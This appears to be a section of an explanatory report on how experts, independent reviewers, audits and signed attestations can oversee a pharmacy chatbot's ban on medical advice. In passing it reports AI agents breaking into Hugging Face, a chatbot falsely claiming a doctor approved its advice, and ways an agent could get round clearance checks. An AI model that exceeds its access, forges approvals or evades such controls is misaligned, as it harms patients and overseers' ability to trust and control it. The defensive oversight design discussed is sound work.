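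Wu and colleagues then compared the recommendations of 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools with these ratings. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models did.

A chatbot that refuses every health question is in much the same position as that adviser. The 37% doesn't carry over to a pharmacy, because in these cases a doctor had already needed a specialist, and a pharmacy customer who gets no answer can still call a doctor. The automated grader was also strict, and often marked advice as missing when a reply only implied it. But withholding answers can still cause harm, and a clinician who reviews only the messages the chatbot sent won't see that harm. Anyone who signs off on a release should therefore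 also review a sample of blocked messages.

The study's method could also help find missing exceptions. Wu and colleagues had eight language models propose good and bad actions for each case, which produced 17,278 suggestions. A physician merged the duplicates with the help of two models, and physicians checked that the remaining actions were plausible. The pharmacy's doctors could collect candidate emergencies for E in the same way and accept or reject each one. This search would cover more than one doctor could remember, though the models might all overlook the same rare condition.

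### The 80% aim in web accessibility

Web designers have divided checks between software and expert judgement in a similar way for two decades. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) to help make websites usable for people with disabilities. W3C's *Requirements for WCAG 2.0 Checklists and Techniques* (2003), a working draft, required each technique for meeting the guidelines' criteria to be testable in one of two ways. A technique was "machine testable" if a known, non-probabilistic algorithm could test it with complete reliability. It was "reliably human testable" if "at least 80% of knowledgeable human evaluators would agree on the conclusion", or if W3C believed they would.

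Under these definitions, a learned check could help a human evaluator but could not replace one. In *acceptance criteria for new success criteria*, a 2016 message to W3C's mailing list, a participant explained that in practice the working group only had to be confident that 8 in 10 human evaluators would agree. As far as the participant knew, nobody had tested whether they did.

In *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010), 22 experts and 27 non-experts evaluated four web pages, and about half of the criteria fell short of 80% agreement. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and the non-experts missed 49%. In *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper, 2012), 25 experienced evaluators audited four pages. Their agreement averaged 70–75%, close to the figure for the Japanese physicians, and almost never reached 80%. About 29% of their verdicts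 were wrong.

Trained novices in the 2012 study agreed with each other as much as the experienced evaluators did, but their results were less accurate. A pharmacy that hired cheaper labellers and checked only whether they agreed with each other would not notice the lower accuracy.

Experts mostly agree on clear cases but can disagree on borderline ones. Fischer (2016) showed colleagues a picture of President Clinton with a range of text descriptions for blind users, and asked which ones should pass. They agreed on some, but not on many that were too short, too long or partly wrong. A pharmacy that tests its labellers only on obvious examples would therefore overestimate their agreement. It should include sentences like "People with kidney disease like yours usually avoid ibuprofen", and measure agreement before the definition goes into use rather than rely on confidence that labellers will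 agree, as W3C did with its evaluators.

### What to do when experts disagree

The easiest remedy for disagreement is to narrow the component. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or contained ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% when there was none. So if clinicians disagree about the blood pressure log, the pharmacy can show them the whole conversation or rule that keeping a record is not an intervention.

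But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so many disagreements will remain even with better wording. A rule can also be made too narrow. Doctors would agree almost perfectly on whether a message names a drug, but a rule that checked only for drug names would allow "Stop your tablet tonight."

Where a dispute remains, the pharmacy can record the dissent. Suppose seven of ten clinicians call a message a recommendation and three do not. If the pharmacy records only the majority's answer, a "no" from the automated check counts as an error. If it keeps all ten labels, it can see that the "no" matches three clinicians' answers, and it can report error rates separately for messages with unanimous labels. Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the full spread of labels for this reason. Written reasons also help, since a lone pharmacist may have objected because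 of a drug interaction that the others forgot.

Disputes that need a single answer before a message can go out can go to a panel. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016), in *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations*, describe two such arrangements. In a German accessibility test, two evaluators grade a page separately and then settle their differences together. In a web design competition, a more experienced judge corrects the scores if two reviewers' scores differ by more than 15 points.

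In their own experiment, 20 novices reviewed a page alone and then in pairs. Working in pairs raised the share of true problems they found by 8% and their agreement by 10%. But the pairs still missed 35% of the problems, whereas in an earlier study the combined lists of two reviewers who never spoke missed 22%. Discussion may lead people to drop problems that only one of them noticed, and it can also make them overconfident. In an older study that the paper cites, 11 usability experts felt they agreed, although the issues they had found alone and in groups overlapped by only 9% on average. Panel members should therefore write down their answers before they talk, and the pharmacy should keep those answers.

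The panel also needs a voting rule. Suppose three clinicians each recognise 80% of forbidden messages, wrongly object to 10% of permitted ones, and err independently.

| Objections needed to stop a message | Forbidden messages stopped | Permitted messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 27% |
| Two | 90% | 3% |
| Three | 51% | 0.1% |

Wu and colleagues required unanimity to avoid overstating severe harm. The pharmacy might prefer to block a message about a child's dose after a single objection.

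### Does signing become a formality?

Critics can fairly object that experts will end up signing whatever is put in front of them. A pharmacist with tens of thousands of stopped messages to review will soon approve anything that looks normal, which gives the company somebody to blame without making customers safer. Wu and colleagues make the related argument that time pressure undermines physicians' oversight of AI, and that rare errors are harder to notice when a system is usually right.

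Careful experts also miss mistakes. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but Hisada and colleagues found one criterion that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. They also found a contradictory pair, in which one criterion awarded 7 points for stopping a medicine and the other deducted 10 for it. Over a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original benchmark.

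Some evidence suggests that experts don't always rubber-stamp AI output. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans, some of them with access to GPT-5.4. They often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them, so they were hardly copying it. But they were writing their own plans, and the risk of rubber-stamping is probably greatest when someone is approving a finished draft, because they can accept it by doing nothing.

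One reply to the objection is to ask experts for fewer signatures. Experts sign off on a definition, a list of exceptions or a release once per version, so they can spend days on each. Only individual messages need approval by the thousand, and the pharmacy can limit that number by having the chatbot draft less advice.

The pharmacy can also detect careless signing by mixing in messages with known errors and counting how many each reviewer catches. It can track how often reviewers change a draft, as the physicians in the g-AMIE study were free to do. Hisada and colleagues hid from their reviewers whether each criterion was a plain translation, a model's draft or a specialist's rewrite. The reviewers flagged 14.1% of the criteria that specialists had left as plain translations and 5.0% of the model's drafts, a difference that would not have appeared if they had approved everything.

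The wording of the statement also matters. The current draft of WCAG 3.0 (W3C, 2026) includes "assertions", which are dated statements by a named role or organisation that it has followed a particular practice. For example, an organisation can assert that it tested captions with people who need them and fixed or reduced the problems they found. "I read this patient's kidney results before approving the message" is a similar statement, and is easier to prove false than "this message is safe". It is also a weaker claim, since a doctor can read the results and misjudge them. W3C does not require assertions for conformance, and has not decided whether it can.

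Defenders of signatures can also argue that even a careless signature identifies who must answer for the harm, which has some value to an injured patient. But holding the signer responsible is unfair if she had only a minute to review each message or no power to refuse to sign. Her freedom to refuse depends partly on who chose her and who pays her.

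## What does independent review add?

The pharmacy's managers normally choose and pay the expert who signs off on V, and they want the chatbot released. An independent reviewer had no part in writing the decomposition and loses nothing by finding a fault in it.

### Four jobs

An expert drafts the decomposition, an engineer turns it into software, an independent reviewer tries to show that it fails, and an officer decides whether to accept the remaining risk. When one person does two of these jobs, some faults become much harder to find.

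| One person is both | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Drafter and engineer | She programs what she meant by R, so nobody notices that her written definition leaves out blood pressure logs |
| Drafter and reviewer | She forgot test results when she wrote V, and forgets them again when she tests it |
| Engineer and reviewer | He tests the check on the phrases he built it to catch |
| Drafter and officer | When there are too many violations, she narrows the definition of R until they disappear |
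| Engineer and officer | He accepts a high miss rate because the alternative is to delay his own release |
| Reviewer and officer | She has already approved the release, so any fault she finds later is evidence against her own decision |

A small pharmacy may not have four people to spare. Combining the drafter and engineer roles is probably the least harmful option, since a separate reviewer can still compare the software with the written definitions. Combining the drafter and reviewer roles seems worst, because then nobody else checks the definitions for mistakes.

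Banks already have a similar reviewing role for the statistical models they use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, calls it "effective challenge". The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI, so it would not apply to a chatbot even at a bank. Standing is easy to overlook, but if the pharmacy's reviewer reports only to the engineer, she can correctly identify a gap in the emergency exception and still be unable to stop the release. The regulators add, reasonably, that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the organisation chart, since a separate department that never reads a conversation is unlikely to find many problems.

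### Deriving the components again

One way to test V is to have the reviewer write her own version without seeing it. She gets the ban, its purpose and the list of what the chatbot must still be able to do. If she saw V first, she would probably edit it instead of thinking about what it left out.

Suppose she arrives at the same five components and adds a sixth, T, for "it interprets a test result". Her rule is:

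> I and (D or R or T) and not A and not E

Six yes-or-no components have 64 combinations. V forbids 6 of them and her rule forbids 7, and a program can list the one on which they differ. In that combination, a personal message interprets a test result but contains no diagnosis or recommendation, and there is no authorisation or emergency. An example is "Your potassium of 6.1 is above the normal range." The managers can now decide whether to forbid such messages, and the drafters don't have to argue about whose rule is better.

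In practice, the two versions will rarely match so neatly. The reviewer might use one component, "it could change what the customer does", where the drafter used two, D and R. Somebody would then have to work out how the components correspond before a program could compare the versions.

Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because both authors may have made the same mistake. For example, both sets of Yu and colleagues' airline rules wrongly blocked cabin upgrades. A reviewer who works from the pharmacy's statement of purpose will also carry over any flaws in it.

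### Judging new borderline cases

The reviewer can also attack V directly, by writing messages close to the line that the drafter has never seen. For example:

- "Most people on your dose take it with food."
- "I'd be worried if that were my rash."
- "Other customers with your symptoms found antihistamines helpful."

Before running the software, the reviewer decides whether each message should go out, based on the ban's purpose, and writes down her verdict and reasons. One message about antihistamines is phrased as a fact about other people, but a customer would surely take it as a suggestion, so she might forbid it.

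If the software lets the message through, the reviewer answers the five components by hand. If R is plainly "yes" under the written definition, V forbids the message, and the learned check was wrong to answer "no". If R is "no" under the definition, the software worked correctly and the drafter has to change the definition. If the reviewer can't tell, the definition is too vague to apply.

These cases expose flaws in the checks but can't show how often customers encounter them. If V fails on 20 of 40 messages that the reviewer invented to break it, its failure rate in ordinary use could still be tiny. Once the engineer has adjusted the checks to handle those messages, a good score on them means little, so the next review needs new ones.

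### Auditing a random sample of live outputs

To estimate how often forbidden messages reach customers, the reviewer has to read messages the chatbot sent to customers. She draws 300 at random, with the conversations around them, and looks for violations.

Suppose she finds none. If 1% of all sent messages were violations, each message she drew would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 300 were clean would be:

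> 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, so she can put the violation rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A handy approximation for a clean sample is to divide 3 by its size. If she does find violations, the upper limit rises:

| Violations found in 300 | Rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A 1% limit is fairly lenient for a busy chatbot. In the earlier example of a million drafts, the pharmacy sent 961,400 messages, of which 1,000, or about 0.1%, were forbidden. A sample of 300 would contain no violations 73% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the reviewer would need to read about 3,000 messages and find no violations, which would take 50 hours at a minute each.

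The calculation also assumes that she recognises every violation she reads. The accessibility experts in the previous section missed 32% of the true problems. A reviewer who missed that share of violations could claim only that the rate was below about 1.5% (1% divided by 0.68). Planting known violations in the sample gives some idea of her miss rate. But if she and the person planting them both think that interpreting a blood test is harmless, that kind of violation won't be planted, and she could miss every real one however large the sample.

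Who draws the sample matters too. If the true violation rate is 1% and the engineer draws ten separate samples of 300, there is a 40% chance that at least one contains no violations, and he could send only that one to the managers. The pharmacy should therefore let the reviewer draw the sample and keep a record of every draw. She also needs a new sample after each change to the model or the rule, because the old one only covers the chatbot as it was before the change.

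### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A company may still be able to choose its reviewer even if it can't choose the sample. The best evidence on the effects of this choice comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant originally hired and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

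Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, and the researchers placed about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Ordinary plants reported paying about 24,000, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit at most of them.
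- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also had readings rechecked at a sample of ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust in the air), auditors reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit, but the rechecks showed 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

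Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the whole result. These plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports the drop as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

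The experiment tested the four changes together, so its results don't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the experiment began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. False reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks. The regulator nevertheless approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012. They took effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of this kind.

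Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and a chatbot's answers are harder to check than a factory's pollution. A second team can measure what comes out of a smokestack, but two honest clinicians may disagree about whether "Most people on your dose take it with food" is a recommendation. If the pharmacy paid reviewers for matching a second reviewer, they might learn to guess the second reviewer's answer instead of giving their own. Paying for accuracy therefore seems safe only for clear cases, such as planted violations that a panel has already agreed on.

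The Gujarat regulator could also fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity. Accurate reports gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up because the regulator acted on them. A reviewer's report on a chatbot would have much less effect if the officer who received it could ignore it without consequence.

Chatbots are in one respect easier to recheck than industrial plants, because a second reviewer can read exactly the same stored message as the first. Pollution varies from day to day, and the audited plants knew the dates in advance, so they could run their filters harder for the visit.

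The cheapest parts of the experiment probably carry over best. Someone outside the chatbot team can choose the reviewer from a list, set the fee in advance and send a fifth of the work to a second reviewer. These measures don't help when a reviewer is honest but mistaken, since the experiment was about auditors who could have reported the truth but often didn't.

### Existing duties in Europe and England

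The EU's AI Act requires a second person to check matches in one narrow area, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face on camera. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

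The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports.

The second person's check helps only if it is done separately, because someone who simply accepts the first person's answer catches no mistakes. The article does not require the two people to work for different organisations, and they check single matches rather than the rule or the software behind them. The pharmacy could use the same arrangement for its riskiest messages, but it would still need someone to review V.

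England's National Health Service requires a named clinician instead. It has one safety standard for manufacturers of health software and another for the organisations that deploy it. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, manufacturers and deploying organisations must each nominate a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. A hospital that bought a triage chatbot under these standards would have its own officer as well as the manufacturer's. The hospital's officer would have some independence, having not built the product. But each officer answers to an organisation that wants to sell or use it, so the role is closer to that of the officer who accepts the risk than to that of the independent reviewer.

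Many NHS bodies do not follow the standards. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports on a study that received responses from 211 of 239 NHS trusts and care boards. The study found that 70.1% of digital deployments lacked documented assurance, and that the organisations averaged 1.1 full-time posts for safety officers. Missing documentation does not prove that the software is unsafe, but about one post per organisation leaves little time to check. The researchers, quoted by BMJ Group (2026), want a professional workforce of safety officers and a regulator that can enforce the rules. NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly to account for AI, and its consultation closed in September 2026.

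### Licensed verifiers

Several American legislatures are considering a different arrangement, in which the state approves private organisations to assess AI systems. California went furthest in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. The first, as set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", though no developer has to hire one. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the other law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and only those on it may carry out certain audits from then on.

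Other states have done less. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April, according to Fathom (2026), which advocates for such verifiers. Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot, and Ohio's *House Bill 628* would create a licence for verifiers. In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill released in June would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to license verifiers to monitor the most powerful models for catastrophic risk. The later FRONTIER Act would also license competing verifiers, according to Fathom.

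Fathom argues for independent review in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* because companies can't be trusted to grade their own work and AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write detailed tests into statutes. It proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and let licensed experts compete to find good ways to check them. This argument is fairly strong for a ban like "no medical advice", because a test written into law in 2026 might list phrases that chatbots no longer use in 2027.

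Competition among verifiers is also the main weakness, because they may compete by being lenient. This is one form of capture, in which the companies under review gain influence over their reviewers. SB 813 lets a company pay its verifier at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. It also requires the agency to consider whether a verifier is independent and to write procedures for suspending one with a conflict of interest. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but auditors still had a reason to build a reputation for leniency, since plants could take their business elsewhere. Under California's law, the state does not assign verifiers or pay them from a pool, so verifiers still have that incentive.

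The more a company gains from a good report, the more reason it has to look for a lenient verifier. Under an earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The change makes a lenient report less valuable but also gives companies less reason to volunteer for a strict one.

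Qualified reviewers may also be scarce. Reviewing the pharmacy's chatbot requires a person or team with knowledge of medicines, statistics and language models. Many of the people who know frontier models best work or have worked for the companies that build them. Xinhua reports a different objection to the California laws from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, which says a separate state regime would add to fragmentation while national and international standards are still developing.

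Reviewers who can't afford a review can end up depending on the company they are reviewing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few reviewers could have paid for that access themselves. Reviewing one ban takes much less work, since a pharmacist could read 300 of the chatbot's messages in about five hours.

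## What does a signed, versioned attestation contain, and what does it prove?

A pharmacist who reads 300 of a chatbot's messages and finds no violations has reviewed only one version of it. Six months later, the pharmacy may have changed the model, the checks and the definition of R, while a manager still tells customers that a pharmacist approved the chatbot. A signed record that identifies exactly what she approved makes it harder to claim that her approval covers the new version. Such records depend on three cryptographic tools: hashes, signatures and append-only logs.

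### Hashes, signatures and logs

A *cryptographic hash* is a short, fixed-length string of characters that a program calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the pharmacy records the hash of its rule, anyone with a copy of the rule can therefore check that the copy matches the pharmacy's text exactly.

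A hash doesn't reveal the text, but someone could guess a short message, hash the guess and compare the hashes. The usual protection is to add secret random characters to the message before hashing it.

A *digital signature* links a record to whoever holds a certain key. A doctor has a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Her software uses the private key and the record to calculate the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the record, but they can't use that key to sign. If somebody changes one digit of the record, the check fails.

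Verifying the signature shows only that someone used the expert's private key. To show that she signed, a trusted body, such as the medical regulator, has to confirm that the key belongs to her, and she has to keep it secure. If the pharmacy keeps the key on its own server to save her time, an engineer with access to it can sign as her.

An *append-only log* is a list that people can add to but can't alter without being caught. In the simplest kind, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If the pharmacy edits entry 40, the hash stored in entry 41 no longer matches. The pharmacy could recalculate entry 41 and everything after it, so someone outside the pharmacy needs to keep a copy of a recent hash. Larger logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

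A receipt from an independent log also shows that a record existed by the time the log accepted it. The date in the record doesn't prove this, because a doctor can type any date before she signs. With the log, the pharmacy can't write an approval in March and pass it off as one from December.

### A sample record

Suppose that version 2.1 of the pharmacy's ban uses the formula V. Helen Marsh, an invented GP, labels 2,000 test messages, and the software then gives its own answers. It misses 40 of the 800 messages that she labelled forbidden (5%) and stops 24 of the 1,200 that she labelled permitted (2%). Her record might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

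| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "I labelled the 2,000 test messages under the version 2.1 definitions before seeing the software's answers. It missed 40 of 800 forbidden messages and stopped 24 of 1,200 permitted ones." | Managers stretching a narrow approval into "a doctor says it's safe" |
| Rule text | Version 2.1, hash 7be1…c09a | Someone rewording R after she signs |
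| Checks | Hash d402…5f7e, covering code, prompts and thresholds | An engineer quietly loosening a threshold |
| Test set | Hash 19ac…e833, covering messages and labels | Someone replacing the missed messages with easier ones |
| Chatbot | Model name and version; hash of its instructions, 63f0…b71d | The pharmacy reusing the approval for a different chatbot |
| Attester | Dr Helen Marsh, GP, licence 0000000 | Approval by someone anonymous or unqualified |
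| Evidence seen | All 2,000 conversations in full; no patient records | The pharmacy implying that she reviewed more than she did |
| Dissent | Tom Reid, pharmacist: the rule should also forbid interpreting test results | The pharmacy burying an objection |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | Confusion about which guidance applied when she signed |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027 | An old approval staying in use indefinitely |
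| Signature | Dr Marsh's, over all the fields above | Anyone altering the record, or Dr Marsh plausibly denying that she signed it |

The test set's hash has to cover the labels as well as the messages. Otherwise, someone could turn a miss into a correct answer by changing the message's label from "forbidden" to "permitted".

A version number alone is weak evidence, because someone can attach the label "2.1" to a different file. For this reason, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, recommend tying every claim about a model release to the hash of the exact files. A pharmacy that runs its own model can do this with the model's files.

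A pharmacy that rents a model over the internet never sees those files, so it has to rely on the model name its provider gives. Signed records from the provider would help only partly. *AEX* (2026) proposes such records for rented models, to show that nobody tampered with a request or its reply on the way. The paper says they do not prove which model weights produced the reply, or that the provider added no hidden instructions. The chatbot field is therefore probably the least reliable one in Dr Marsh's record.

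### Checking evidence before an action

Such records also have to be checked before anyone relies on them. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes how software could do this before an AI agent takes an irreversible action. The agent can plan freely but cannot carry out the action itself. It collects signed statements from independent sources and submits them to a separate program, called the hub, which decides whether the action goes ahead.

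In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to prescribe a controlled drug. The hub gives the request a random identifier, such as int-9d2e, and lists the statements that the agent must collect. One comes from the patient's electronic health record and another from a drug-interaction service. The third confirms the prescriber's registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which American prescribers need for controlled drugs. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub then makes five checks:

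1. **Signature.** The hub tests each statement against a public key that the source registered in advance. The agent doesn't hold the sources' private keys, so it can't write its own clearance.
2. **Binding to one declared action.** Every statement must contain int-9d2e. A clearance left over from yesterday's prescription has a different identifier, so the hub rejects it.
3. **Freshness.** The hub rejects any statement that has expired.
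4. **Completeness.** All three statements must be there.
5. **Fixed policy.** The hub applies a rule written in advance to the signed facts. The interaction check must be clear, the DEA registration valid and the patient at least 18. For a controlled drug, the registration must also cover that drug's legal class. If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the hub needs a signed receipt showing that the release of the earlier medical records went through.

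The hub refuses the request if any check fails. All five checks are exact, so an auditor who reruns them on the logged statements will get the same decision.

The paper's sample statement from the interaction service records only that the check was clear and that the drug is a controlled substance. It names neither the patient nor the drug. Unless the identifier refers to the same patient and drug at every source, an agent could get clearance for one drug and prescribe another. Salfeld-Nebgen built a prototype but reports no trial in a clinic, so it is hard to know how often such mix-ups would happen.

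### Authorising one message

The pharmacy can use the same five checks for A, which stands for the clinician's authorisation in the formula. Suppose the chatbot drafts "Your doctor has reviewed this and asks you to stop the tablet tonight." Nobody has reviewed the advice yet, so the sentence is false when the chatbot writes it. The hub gives the draft an identifier and passes it to the patient's doctor, who reads the notes and decides whether the advice is right.

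If she approves, she signs a record containing the identifier, the patient, the hash of the exact text, her decision and an expiry time of midnight. The medical register separately confirms that her licence is current. The hub sends the message only if both statements pass.

| What goes wrong | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The chatbot writes its own approval | Signature |
| The chatbot adds "and take ibuprofen for the pain" | Binding (the hash of the text doesn't match) |
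| The app addresses the message to another patient | Binding (the patient doesn't match) |
| The app tries to send the message the next morning | Freshness |
| The register doesn't reply | Completeness |
| The doctor signed a record that says "do not send" | Fixed policy |

The expiry matters here because "tonight" means a different night if the message arrives the next morning. Even a few hours may be too long, since the doctor could sign at six and a new blood result at seven could change her mind. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this gap between checking and acting, and suggests a short expiry or checking just before the action that the attestation hasn't been withdrawn.

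The doctor should sign the patient's question along with the reply, because a reply like "Yes, that's fine" could approve almost anything. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes secure hardware that signs a hash of the user's input and the reply together, in a fresh record for each reply. The record proves that a particular safety filter ran before the user got that reply. It involves no clinician, so it could support the pharmacy's learned checks but not A.

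Salfeld-Nebgen warns that collecting several statements for each action adds delay and engineering work that may be excessive for routine operations. The pharmacy would have little reason to collect them for the sentence "Ibuprofen is a common treatment for headache."

### What should void a release attestation

The doctor's signature on the stop-tonight message covers one text for one patient for a few hours, so it is no evidence about the next thing the chatbot writes. Dr Marsh's signature on version 2.1 covers a very large number of messages that she will never read. If real messages resemble the test set, about one forbidden message in 20 will get past the checks she signed for, so her record can't show that any particular message is acceptable.

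A message approval can simply expire, but a release attestation may stop being accurate long before its expiry date. At least five events should void it:

| Event | What it undermines | How the pharmacy finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The error rates, because the new model may word its advice in ways the test set lacks | The model's hash or version name no longer matches |
| Changed instructions | The error rates, because "be warm and specific" may produce more recommendations | The hash no longer matches |
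| A revised check | The counts of 40 misses and 24 false alarms | The hash no longer matches |
| New clinical guidance | The list of emergencies behind E, and possibly some labels | A named person watches for it |
| A lapsed licence | The pharmacy's claim that a licensed doctor answers for the release | A daily search of the medical register |

Software can handle most of these. Each time the chatbot starts, it can compare the current hashes with those in the record and switch to a fixed message if they differ. A rented model is harder to check because the provider may alter it without changing its name. The pharmacy could send it the same few hundred questions every night and look for a shift in the answers, although ordinary randomness would cause some false alarms.

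A medical body can revise its advice on strokes without changing any hash, so someone has to read the new guidance and decide whether it affects the rule. The pharmacy should name that person in advance.

Voiding the record for a lapsed licence is the most debatable of the five. If Dr Marsh retires in February, the labels she wrote in November are still as reliable as before. But the pharmacy no longer has a licensed doctor who answers for the release, so it should ask another doctor to review the evidence and sign again. If the regulator strikes her off for dishonesty, someone should redo the labels too.

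Poor results in use could also void an attestation. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes machine-readable risk labels for AI systems, with certificates that lapse if monitoring data, such as the incident rate, diverge from the certified values. Under that rule, an audit that found a miss rate of 12% instead of the certified 5% would void the pharmacy's record, even if nobody had changed anything.

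### From version 2.1 to version 2.2

Suppose on 11 January 2027 a customer types in her blood test result, and the chatbot replies, "Your potassium of 6.1 is above the normal range." She assumes it can wait and ends up in hospital. V permits that reply, so none of the checks failed. The managers open the record, find Reid's objection and decide to change the rule.

1. The pharmacy immediately sends all questions about test results to its staff before they reach the chatbot. The chatbot and its checks stay the same, so the hashes still match.
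2. The drafter adds T, the component for interpreting test results, and writes a definition with examples. The rule's text now has a new hash.
3. The engineer builds a learned check for T, which changes the hash of the checks.
4. Dr Marsh relabels the test set. Thirty messages that she had labelled permitted are now forbidden. She also labels 200 new messages about test results, half of them forbidden, which makes 930 forbidden messages and 1,270 permitted ones.
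5. An independent reviewer tries borderline messages of her own and finds that the software blocks "Your test results are ready." The engineer fixes this, so the hash changes again and the team has to rerun the whole test.
6. The final version misses 51 forbidden messages (5.5%) and stops 38 permitted ones (3.0%). Dr Marsh signs a record for version 2.2 with these figures, the new hashes and the hash of the version 2.1 record.
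7. An outside log accepts the record and returns a receipt.
8. The pharmacy switches to version 2.2, marks the old record as withdrawn and lets the chatbot receive questions about test results again.

The miss rates of 5% for the earlier version and 5.5% for the later one come from different tests, so they don't show that the rate rose. Version 2.1 had no check for T, so it could have missed as many as 170 of the 930 messages, or 18%. The pharmacy should run both versions on the same messages before anyone compares their miss rates.

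The old record stays in the log. If the customer sues, a court can see which rule applied on 11 January, who signed for it, and that a pharmacist had objected to the gap. Because a court could read them, some managers will be tempted to discourage written objections. The independent reviewer could guard against that by collecting the objections herself.

### Formats already in use

The pharmacy wouldn't need to invent a format for these records, because three existing families of standards cover most of what it needs, although they were designed for software and credentials rather than medical advice.

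*in-toto* is a format for signed claims about how a piece of software was made. Under its *Statement layer specification*, a statement lists the files it covers with their hashes, names the type of claim, and then gives the claim. Dr Marsh's rule text, checks and test set would go in the list of files, and her claim, evidence and dissent in the last part. The project's maintainers vet claim types for common uses, but the pharmacy would probably have to define its own. in-toto graduated in April 2025 at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source software (CNCF, 2025). Its *Specifications* page lists version 1.0 of the attestation framework as stable, though the maintainers still describe the framework as under development.

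SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a design for the log. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues compare registering a statement to having it notarised. The log's operator checks the signature, applies a published policy, adds the statement and returns a receipt. If the statement is sensitive, for example because it concerns a patient, the signer can submit a hash instead of the text.

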